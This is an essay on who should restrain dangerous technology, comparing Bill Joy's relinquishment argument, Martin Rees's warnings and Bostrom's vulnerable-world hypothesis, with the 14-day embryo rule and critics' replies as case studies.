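# Who should hold back dangerous technology: scientists, scientific communities or states, from Bill Joy to Nick Bostrom

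## Three answers to the question of who should hold a technology back

Technological restraint is the choice not to develop, publish or use something because of the harm it could do. It can be as small as one researcher leaving a result unpublished, or as large as a treaty in which most governments give up a class of weapons. An argument for restraint has three parts. The diagnosis explains what the danger is and where it comes from. The agent of restraint is the person or body that the argument relies on to stop the technology's development or use. The means of enforcement is whatever holds people to the restraint, from their own conscience to the threat of prison.

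An argument can fail at any of these points. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the chosen agent may be unable to reach the people who could do the harm, or may have no way to notice and stop a breach. Bill Joy (2000), Martin Rees (2003) and Nick Bostrom (2019) made three of the best-known arguments of this kind, and they gave different answers about who should hold a technology back.

### The authors and their diagnoses

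Joy, a computer engineer, had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when the magazine Wired published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. Software he wrote as a graduate student grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he cited his career as evidence that he was not a Luddite. He traced his alarm to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous because their products can copy themselves and because anyone with the right knowledge could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities.

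Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist, was Britain's Astronomer Royal when his book appeared in 2003, as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He became president of the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences, in December 2005. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, he said he wrote it as a generally concerned scientist, not specifically as an astronomer. He estimated a 50 percent chance that in the coming century civilization would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He argued that new technology is giving individuals and small groups a power to do harm that only states used to have. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, summed up the change as a shift from two superpowers to any disaffected teenager.

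Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in the journal Global Policy in 2019. He traces the danger to institutions. In his view, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate, so continued invention may at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely. He left open whether this hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

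The diagnoses overlap, since Joy also feared what extreme individuals would be able to do. But the difference in emphasis matters, as it determines what a remedy must change. Someone who fears nanotechnology can propose to stop it, whereas someone who thinks the weakness lies in the world order will expect a ban on any one technology to give temporary protection at best, because the next invention may raise the same problem.

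### Who restrains whom

Restraint is difficult partly because dangerous research often looks like useful research. Knowledge or equipment is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Salloch, an ethicist at University Medicine Greifswald, cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and produced a strain that affected mice previously resistant to the virus. Rees said in the Vision interview that society cannot avoid the risks of a discovery without also denying itself the benefits.

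In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Douglas says that an agent faces a dual-use problem when considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge that people could use well or badly, and when the risk of bad use is high enough that it is unclear whether it is permissible to go ahead. The definition covers anyone with influence over the creation or spread of knowledge, so funders and journal editors can face a dual-use problem as well as scientists.

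Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, lists these deciders in biology. Individual scientists choose what to study and what to submit for publication. Universities regulate their members' work, professional societies write codes of conduct, and publishers decide what reaches the public. Governments control funding and dangerous materials, and international bodies can set policy across borders. The list has no separate entry for companies, which is a gap for this subject because Joy had already observed in 2000 that corporations did almost all the work on the technologies that worried him.

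Voluntary abstention is an individual scientist's decision not to do, or not to publish, a piece of work. Self-regulation means rules that a scientific community sets for its own members, such as a moratorium or a code of conduct. Scientists usually defend it by arguing that they understand the work better than any outsider could. Salloch accepts that self-regulation protects freedom of inquiry but sees in it a bias towards avoiding restrictions on research. State control has the opposite drawback, a threat to academic freedom, and she concludes that preventing the misuse of biology requires both self-regulation and state control.

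Verification is checking, by inspection or monitoring, whether those who promised restraint are keeping their promise. It is separate from punishment, since someone still has to act when an inspector finds a forbidden experiment. Dual-use work makes verification harder because an inspector may find the same equipment and organisms in innocent and guilty laboratories.

The amount of verification a restraint needs depends on how many people it must cover and how many breaches the world can tolerate. Suppose each of *n* people can do some forbidden thing, and each independently has the same small probability *p* of doing it. The probability that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about 1 percent for ten people, 63 percent for a thousand, and more than 99.9 percent for ten thousand. The inputs are invented, but Bostrom makes the general point that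 the probability approaches one as the number of independent actors grows. A level of honesty that would be excellent in a small specialty may therefore not be enough to prevent a danger that any of ten thousand people could set off.

### Four questions about coercion

Comparing remedies as more or less coercive requires something to compare. Four questions serve the purpose:

- Whom does the restraint bind?
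- Must those people consent to it?
- What does somebody watch?
- What happens to a person who refuses?

The limit on how long scientists may grow human embryos in the laboratory is a simple example, because Britain applied much the same kind of restraint first through the profession and then through criminal law. The limit is 14 days after fertilisation. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule* recounts that an ethics board of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed it in 1979, and that a British committee of inquiry under Baroness Warnock endorsed it in 1984. The limit has a biological basis, since the primitive streak, which marks the beginnings of the brain and spinal cord, appears around day 14. This is also the last stage at which the embryo can become twins.

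An embryologist who reads the 1979 proposal could resolve to stop at day 14. Nobody else would need to know about the promise, and the embryologist could change it overnight.

The professional form came in March 1985, when the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority to oversee the field until Parliament legislated. According to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue entry, a centre applied for a licence and enclosed its research proposal, members of the authority normally visited, and the authority then decided. In the same month, a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to open talks with the learned societies on an updated voluntary code for medical and biological research. She replied that keeping the existing guidelines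 relevant was a matter for the organisations themselves, according to Hansard (1985), the parliamentary record.

Five years later Parliament took the matter over with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license and inspect. The maximum prison sentence was ten years for doing what no licence can authorise, which includes keeping an embryo past the limit, two years for working without a licence where one could have been granted, and six months for intentionally obstructing a warrant.

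| | Personal promise | Professional licensing, 1985 | Criminal law, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | One researcher | Centres that apply for a licence | Everyone in the United Kingdom |
| **Consent** | Needed, and easy to withdraw | Needed, through the application | Not needed |
| **What somebody watches** | Nothing | Research proposals, and centres during visits | Licensed centres, with search warrants in reserve |
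| **What happens on refusal** | A bad conscience | No licence, but no criminal penalty | Loss of the licence, or prison |

The four answers need not all become stricter at the same time. The voluntary scheme of 1985 already sent visitors into laboratories, so inspection began before compulsion. The statutory regulator, the HFEA, has severe sanctions but lacks a mild one. It complained in a briefing for Parliament (*House of Lords debate*, 2026) that it can suspend or remove a clinic's licence but cannot fine the clinic. Who imposes a restraint also does not determine how coercive it is. Salloch points out that the same German research ethics committees that only advise physicians under the profession's own code must, by law, approve a drug trial before it can start.

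National law also applies only within a country's borders. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of the limit, but in some it is binding law and in others softer guidance. A researcher working in a country that has only guidance does not face the prison sentence that British law threatens. That may be tolerable for embryo research, but it would not be for a technology that could cause a worldwide disaster from any one country.

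For most of its history, the 14-day rule did not prevent scientists from doing anything they were able to do, because until recently they could not keep human embryos alive in culture for that long. Now they can, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that laboratories destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. The HFEA has recommended that the government extend the limit. Decades of compliance are weak evidence that a rule can restrain scientists if they had no means of breaking it, and the same is true of compliance with any moratorium on work that nobody yet knows how to do.

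The example is also easy because a breach would endanger few people. A scientist who grew an embryo to day 20 would break the law and offend many people's moral convictions, but would put no city at risk, so the state can wait for a breach and punish it. If one breach could kill millions, punishment would come too late, and whoever holds the technology back would have to find and stop people before they act. This changes the third question more than the fourth, because somebody must then monitor preparations as well as results, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

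### Conscience, community, state

Readers often place Joy, Rees and Bostrom along the same line as the embryo rule, with Joy appealing to the scientist's conscience, Rees to the scientific community, and Bostrom to the state and to institutions above it. On this reading, coercion increases as the diagnosis moves from particular technologies to the structure of the world order. This reading has some support. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath, Rees spoke of scientists' obligations to the wider public, and Bostrom described the surveillance of whole populations.

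Each text contains something that does not fit this reading easily. Joy also called for verification on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, and expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Rees told Vision that scientists cannot make these decisions alone, and that enforcing regulations worldwide would be very hard, which casts doubt on whether states could hold a technology back either. Bostrom's paper describes by far the most intrusive arrangement of the three, but he declined to judge whether the arguments for moving towards it outweigh those against.

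## Bill Joy, 2000: scientists give up dangerous research, and inspectors check

Joy's essay in Wired is mostly a warning. In a few paragraphs near the end, he proposes a remedy that combines an appeal to scientists' consciences with treaties and inspectors, and he argues that nothing milder would work. He later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that a set of solutions would have made the piece less striking. The brevity of the remedy probably helps explain why readers remember the appeal to conscience.

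### Why Joy wanted to limit knowledge

Joy's argument begins with self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but one robot that copies itself can become many. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or take down a network, and he expected the same failure to do far more damage in the physical world. Talking to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he compared the danger to influenza. Once someone releases something that spreads like flu, the harm can grow far beyond the original act without any further effort.

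Joy had a different fear for each field. In genetic engineering, he feared a "White Plague", named after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who goes mad when his family is murdered and releases a disease that kills selectively. On nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, he drew on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined assemblers, tiny machines that could make almost any product cheaply, and warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. In robotics, Joy thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and that a robot species able to copy itself would be a small step further.

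Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought the new technologies would need none of these, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He had already told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999 that small, portable technologies are harder to control and therefore more dangerous (Joy 2000, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*). He added in the interview with Walker that genetics and nanotechnology were becoming computer work, which would lower the barrier to entry until it disappeared.

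Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. This is a problem for an oath, because a promise to avoid harmful work restrains only people who can see that their work is harmful.

Joy then considered two ways of living with the technologies. The first was for humanity to spread into space, but he asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and he suspected that the dangers would follow the colonists. The second was to build defences. Joy cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had dismissed the idea of a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles as nonsense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. He concluded that nobody could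 build shields against these technologies in time, and that developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

This is the weakest step in Joy's argument. He generalised to three whole fields from one military programme and one machine that did not exist, and he did not discuss vaccines, which are also a defence. He gave Walker a better reason: the defender has to stop every virus, including ones nobody has seen before, while an attacker needs only one to get through. This makes defence difficult, but a defence that stops most attacks or limits their spread may still be worth having.

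Having ruled out escape and defence, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology, or the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. He included knowledge because anyone can copy an idea, whereas governments can guard uranium, which somebody has to mine and refine. If knowledge is all a person needs to do harm, restraint has to come before the discovery spreads. This is control at the source, which restricts who discovers or publishes something. The alternative, control at the point of use, means watching everyone who could misuse it.

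Joy knew that he was attacking a basic value of science. He argued that if unlimited development of knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, people must re-examine even their belief in open inquiry. To show that the danger might be this serious, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both figures are personal judgements, so they are better grounds for concern than for any particular remedy.

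Joy never listed what he wanted scientists to give up. He wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and "certain" technologies within the three fields. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. Most of his critics thought he meant entire fields.

### The remedy in full

Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country. He explained that creating the weapons would take an enormous effort, but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the country would be safer without them. Countries agreed to similar restraint in two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy wanted to extend it to the new technologies, and he hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help to create a habit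 of relinquishment. He thought that even a cut to 100 nuclear weapons worldwide would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons.

Such promises need checking, and Joy thought that the atomic scientists had faced a simpler problem in 1945. Commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were fairly easy to separate. Atomic tests were hard to hide, and radioactivity was easy to measure. Governments could also keep military research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had none of these advantages, because companies were developing them for sale and the same work could serve civil or military ends.

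Joy argued that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Weapons-grade uranium has few innocent explanations, but equipment for making DNA at a drug company proves nothing. Inspectors would have to ask what the company intends to make, and it may refuse to answer because its research plans are trade secrets. Joy therefore suggested new forms of intellectual property protection, so that firms could open their work to inspectors without losing it to competitors, but he did not describe them. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called this an interesting idea but found the verification regime not very practical.

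Joy's precedent for inspection was also awkward. He asked for a regime like the one for biological weapons, but far larger. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 2003 that the Soviet Union had extensively violated the biological weapons treaty. Dyson still thought the world far better off with the treaty, because it gives other countries legal grounds to complain and act. Those grounds are a good reason to have a treaty, but they do not show that inspectors can find a hidden laboratory.

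Joy made the code of conduct part of verification. He wrote that checking compliance would also require scientists and engineers to adopt strong ethical rules resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. Inspectors cannot be in every laboratory, but the people who work there know what is going on. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, the Institute for Social Invention in London had proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists, engineers and executives.

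Joy said that the code would answer a call by Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe asked all scientists to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. His call is more definite than an oath to do no harm because he named the work to stop. It also suits weapons laboratories, whose staff know what they are making. Joy extended it to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where researchers may be unable to tell whether a result will be used for a medicine or a weapon.

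The Manhattan Project also gave Joy a reason not to rely on individual consciences. Fear that Hitler might get the bomb had motivated the work, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, though some of the physicists felt that perhaps it should stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, argued for continuing, but Joy thought the work went on mainly because of momentum, as the first test was so close. He concluded that scientists must think about consequences early, before a project becomes hard to stop.

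Shortly after the essay, Joy published a list of first steps in The Washington Post, and The New York Review of Books reproduces it. He asks scientists, technologists and corporate leaders to vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction, and he proposes an international body to examine the dangers of new technology in public. Companies would have to insure themselves against the consequences of their work. Promising technologies that are too dangerous for the market would come under international control, and only the most dangerous would be given up altogether. The list is more practical than the essay because it allows for options between free development and a complete ban. Joy told Reiss that he wished it had received more attention.

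The proposals combine professional restraint with restraint imposed by states, and the four questions about coercion have different answers for each.

| | Code of conduct and Bethe's call | Treaties with verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Scientists and engineers who accept it | States that join, and the companies and laboratories under their law |
| **Consent** | Needed from each person | Needed from states, but not from each laboratory |
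| **What somebody watches** | Colleagues' work, through whistleblowers | Physical sites and activity in cyberspace |
| **What happens on refusal** | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

The largest gap in Joy's remedy is enforcement. He acknowledged that verification would reduce privacy and freedom of action, but his essay proposes no punishment for a company that shuts out the inspectors and no response to a country that refuses to sign an agreement. He wrote that the future would be much less dangerous if humanity could agree, as a species, on what it wanted, but dangerous technology is harder to hold back when it cannot agree.

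### How much to give up

Kurzweil replied in October 2000 in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), and he agreed with most of what Joy said about the dangers. He said that he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers far-fetched, and he expected routine biotechnology laboratories to become able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He disagreed with Joy about what he called the granularity of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at once.

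He opposed abandoning whole fields for several reasons. People with cancer and other diseases would lose treatments. Nanotechnology could not be stopped as a whole, because it came from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, and people were pursuing it through many separate projects with different goals. A broad ban would also push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

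Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and have to fetch them from a secure central server. Whoever controls the server can therefore stop the copying.

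In this reply, Kurzweil argued that bans drive work out of sight. He did not argue here that a broad ban would need a totalitarian state to enforce it, a claim sometimes attributed to him. His own remedy also involved coercion, since it included regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement. He pointed out that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting to monitor a substantial flow of telephone calls.

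Joy has a reasonable answer on scope, because his wording allows for a narrow relinquishment. His rule about verification creates a difficulty for Kurzweil on enforcement, because the narrower the ban, the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work next to it. An inspector could in principle notice that a country has a nanotechnology industry, but would need far more access to find out whether one machine among thousands can copy itself outdoors. Fine-grained relinquishment gives up fewer benefits but may require closer inspection. Kurzweil also conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, so it cannot protect against engineered pathogens.

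Kurzweil was more hopeful than Joy about defence. He wrote that computer viruses had once seemed able to destroy the networks they lived in, but that the "immune system" of countermeasures had kept the damage to much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and communication links. He granted that such viruses are not usually deadly, but thought this strengthened his point, because people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. Even an intense response may not be enough, however, because the first outbreak of an engineered disease could kill a great many people before anyone had a vaccine, whereas engineers can repair a network after an attack has exposed a weakness.

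### Rivals who would not stop

Max More, a philosopher, wrote the most hostile of these replies. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered them medical, material and military advantages. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so it had little hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from pursuing the new technologies. More added that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He came closer than Kurzweil to calling relinquishment totalitarian, but he left the argument that it leads to authoritarian control for a separate response.

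More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little and may bring an infinite reward. An inequality helps explain his objection. Relinquishment is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without relinquishment, *q* is the probability with it, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, and *B* is the benefit given up. However large *L* is, relinquishment is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe. More thought that a global ban had practically no chance, and that a partial ban would make *q* larger than *p*, because responsible people would stop their research while those full of hatred or authoritarian ambition continued. He also thought *B* was much larger than Joy allowed, since it includes cures for diseases that kill people every day.

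The factual part of the disagreement is about whether possessing a dangerous technology protects anyone. Biological weapons are a good example for Joy's argument, because a country that gives up its stock loses little protection. The stock cannot cure an infected population, and terrorists might steal from it. More's argument is stronger for knowledge that also helps defenders, such as how a pathogen evades the immune system. The two also disagree about ethics, which no treaty could settle. More said that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the best choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge.

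Competition between states adds a further problem. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that prohibiting or heavily regulating AI research would empower the worst nations on earth. States can gain a military advantage from AI, so each has a reason to continue the research even if it has promised to stop. Even a government that wanted to stop would find it very difficult to keep individuals from doing the research. He recommended that the United States support civilian work on "friendly" AI, meaning AI that does not endanger humans, partly because friendly systems might help prevent less friendly ones from emerging.

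Joy had called a race perhaps the greatest risk. But he also wrote that in 2000, unlike during the Manhattan Project, there was no war and no implacable enemy, and that habits, desires and the economic system were driving the work. His hope for agreement depended heavily on these conditions. If McGinnis is right about military advantage, governments have the same motive to continue as they had in 1945, and the technologies are harder to inspect.

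### Other brakes, and the freedom to inquire

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) argued in *Don't Count Society Out* that Joy had overlooked the restraints that already exist. They accused him of tunnel vision, by which they meant predicting a technology's course as if nothing around it could change it. They recalled that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household nuclear power and cars with a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. Langer had missed both the technical obstacles and the protests, regulators and rival fuel producers that would shape the nuclear industry.

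Their best evidence comes from genetically modified food. In the late 1990s biotechnology seemed unstoppable, but protesters, consumers and regulators soon worsened its prospects. Monsanto had to suspend research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars from contaminated crops.

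These brakes worked because the companies needed customers and permits. They would not work on a small group that makes a pathogen in secret and sells nothing, the case Joy's phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" describes. They are more relevant to his other fear, an ordinary business venture that goes wrong. But the StarLink costs came after the corn had contaminated other crops, and a self-replicating product might not leave time for the market to react.

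Brown and Duguid also expected replicating machines to remain fragile and dependent on controlled environments, and robots to lack the conversation and common sense of a five-year-old for a long time. The prediction about conversation now looks wrong, since language models talk fluently about almost any subject. The point about fragility doesn't depend on that prediction, and it is still a fair reply to the fear that artificial replicators would overrun the biosphere.

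Brown and Duguid thought individual refusal by scientists of good conscience was a weak remedy compared with the threat. They were right, but their criticism leaves out the treaties and inspectors. They wanted new institutions, and Joy had similarly told Walker that society lacked the mechanisms to choose a direction for technology and would have to develop them. The two sides disagreed more about the size of the danger. Brown and Duguid warned that exaggerating it also harms people. Thomas Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they feared that overestimating the new threats could make civil liberties look like an expendable luxury.

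Dyson objected on grounds of freedom. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, he and Joy had debated whether technology was out of control. Joy took an extreme position in favour of precaution, and the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. As he recounts in The New York Review of Books, Dyson agreed that the dangers were real but strongly opposed the remedies, which he regarded as censorship of scientific inquiry by national or international authorities. He cited *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 speech against the licensing of books. Milton accepted that books could do great harm and that the state might punish them "thereafter", but he rejected censorship before publication. Dyson proposed applying Milton's argument to science by replacing "book" with "experiment".

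He anticipated the objection that releasing an organism is irreversible in a way that publishing a book is not. He wrote that books had helped to fuel Europe's religious wars, so Parliament had good reason to think their effects were lethal and irreversible too. But punishing someone afterwards requires a culprit who can be caught and a society still able to punish, and Joy was worried about events that might leave neither.

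Dyson's own example also complicates his position, because it involved restricting research in advance. He praised biologists for pausing gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and then agreeing on guidelines, and he approved of the guidelines' outright ban on the most dangerous experiments. He accepted these limits because biologists adopted them voluntarily, so he and Joy disagreed largely about who should forbid dangerous research.

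### From inspectors to insurers

By December 2003 Joy had moved towards Dyson's view of who should act. Reiss asked him whether he wanted something like the war on terrorism, with its effects on civil liberties, but aimed at technology. Joy replied that he was not saying the government should do it. He said that centralised strategies did not work, and gave the example of Total Information Awareness, a US government surveillance programme. He wanted people in the scientific communities to police themselves, with an oath and with international organisations taking the lead in promoting ethical behaviour. His model was Pugwash, a series of conferences on arms control that began in 1957.

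This differs from the emphasis in 2000, although Joy said that he stood by everything he had written. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he feared a police state that justified itself as protection from terrorists. He said that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. In the essay, relinquishment had meant losing some liberty, because somebody had to verify it. He now saw it as a way to protect liberty, because there would be less reason to watch everyone if the dangerous tools did not exist.

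Joy was not confident in his solutions, however. He told Reiss that he had written two book manuscripts since the essay and was holding back the second, on remedies, because he was not satisfied with the remedies. He answered "Catastrophe" when asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do.

In 2005, scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. The US Department of Health and Human Services put the full genome in a public database, which the journal Science had made a condition of publishing the research. Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called the release extremely foolish. They wrote that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions, and its makers would not need plutonium or enriched uranium.

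They proposed that researchers publish insights, such as which mutation made the virus so virulent, but not the complete genome sequence. Scientists who gave suitable security assurances might still receive the sequence. They also called for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a discussion of the proper roles of governments, scientists and industry. Their joint article suggests that Kurzweil had been right to describe the two men's dispute as one about granularity. Their proposals were a form of control at the source, but they restricted only publication, not the research itself.

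The article also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses. In 2000 Joy had written that such defences were unachievable or undesirable, which was one of his reasons for calling relinquishment the only realistic alternative. By 2006 his venture-capital firm had announced $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation, including antivirals, rapid diagnostics and vaccines that could be produced quickly. If defences can reduce the danger, relinquishment becomes one measure among several, and the case for it depends on how much risk the defences leave.

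In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), an interview conducted at that year's Technology Entertainment Design (TED) conference, Joy still wanted to limit access to some information, and he insisted that a society must not give up the rule of law to fight terrorism. He now emphasized insurance more, an idea from his Washington Post list. Insurers would estimate a product's risk and charge accordingly, so dangerous products would become expensive and companies would withdraw the most dangerous ones. Economic estimates of risk, instead of regulators' evaluations of safety, would determine which drugs reached the market. Joy described the result as less regulation and more accountability.

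Joy had therefore shifted responsibility for restraint, at least in emphasis, from states and scientists together in 2000 to scientific communities in 2003 and partly to insurers by 2006. Neither shift made the remedy more coercive. Joy had already noted the difficulty with insurance in a footnote to the 2000 essay, citing David Forrest's argument about nanotechnology. Forrest argued that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should ever undertake the work. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation as protection, which he did not find comforting. Insurance may still discipline companies that could pay for the large accidents they might cause, but it cannot restrain someone who wants to cause a disaster and never applies for a policy.

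## Martin Rees, 2003 onwards: scientists have a duty, but their moratoria may no longer hold

Joy wanted scientists to make promises and inspectors to check that they kept them. Rees shared much of Joy's alarm but doubted that anyone could check enough people. In two decades of books, lectures and interviews, he has asked scientists to accept a special responsibility for their work, but has given reasons to think their agreements will not hold.

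### One person, by error or terror

Like Joy, Rees thought the new technologies were harder to control than nuclear weapons. Biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that many university and industrial laboratories own, and a cyberattack needs no special building. In *Dark Material* (2006), a lecture in memory of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, Rees concluded that a single person would be able to cause massive disruption "through error or terror", using techniques accessible to millions.

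In *Curtains For Us All?* (2017), Rees explained why he feared lone individuals more than governments or organised terrorists. A group with a definite aim has a reason not to release a pathogen, because it cannot control whom the pathogen kills. This would not deter someone who believes there are too many people on the planet and does not care which of them die. Rees thought such a person unlikely, but argued that even one would be too many because the damage could be colossal.

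Rees also thought society had become more vulnerable. English villages kept functioning in the fourteenth century even when the Black Death almost halved their populations. In an interview with Tucker (2019) in *Observer*, he said that a pandemic today would overwhelm hospitals before cases reached 1 percent of the population, and that social order would then break down. Within months, Covid-19 had overwhelmed hospitals in many places, but social order mostly held, so Rees was probably too pessimistic about how people behave in an epidemic of that severity.

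### The wager with Steven Pinker

Rees bet money on his diagnosis through Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The Independent reported in 2003 that he had staked $1,000 on the prediction the year before. Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease, took up the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

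The two men set out their disagreement in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a joint article for the New Statesman. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those few have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that lone geniuses rarely achieve technological feats, and that complicated plots tend to fail because of incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replied that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. He also argued that a long record of gradual improvement is poor evidence about rare, extreme events, just as a sudden loss can wipe out years of financial gains.

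Covid-19 caused more than the million casualties the bet required, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker immediately agreed to wait for better evidence because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test for their bet. As the science writer Matt Ridley described it in December 2024, Rees would win if, by the end of that year, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that they had taken the criterion and deadline from a question posted by a user called Tamay on the forecasting site Metaculus. The question resolved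 "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

The result of the bet is weak evidence of who was right. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker, who won, put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so he thought he had probably lost on the facts. As Ridley pointed out, most of the eleven agencies had taken no position. A laboratory leak would also support only part of Rees's diagnosis. It would show that professional researchers can cause a worldwide disaster by accident, which is a reason to inspect known laboratories, but not that a lone fanatic can cause one on purpose.

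Rees also told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. He and Pinker had added in their joint article that proof of a leak might turn people against science and lead to crippling regulation. These worries are understandable, but they conflict with any system of restraint that depends on verification. Inspectors cannot learn from a breach, and governments cannot respond to it, if everyone is safer not knowing whether it happened.

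### Which science to slow down

Rees wanted to slow some scientific work, and he called one chapter of his 2003 book "Slowing science down?". In *End of the world*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park quotes Rees's appeal for "a circumspect attitude" to innovations that carry even a small threat of catastrophe. One of the book's cases was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists had raised the possibility that its concentrated energy could destroy the Earth, although every scientist agreed that this was highly unlikely. Rees thought such experiments raised an extreme form of the problem of who should decide whether to go ahead, which Park considered the most important issue in the book.

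In *Existential Risks*, a paper dated May 2014, Rees thought the media had been right to press physicists on the dangers of accelerators. Designers of nuclear power stations must convince regulators that the probability of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. If an experiment threatened the entire Earth, the public might reasonably demand odds of disaster below one in a billion, or even one in a trillion. Rees admitted he would be uncomfortable giving a congressional committee such an assurance based on theory alone.

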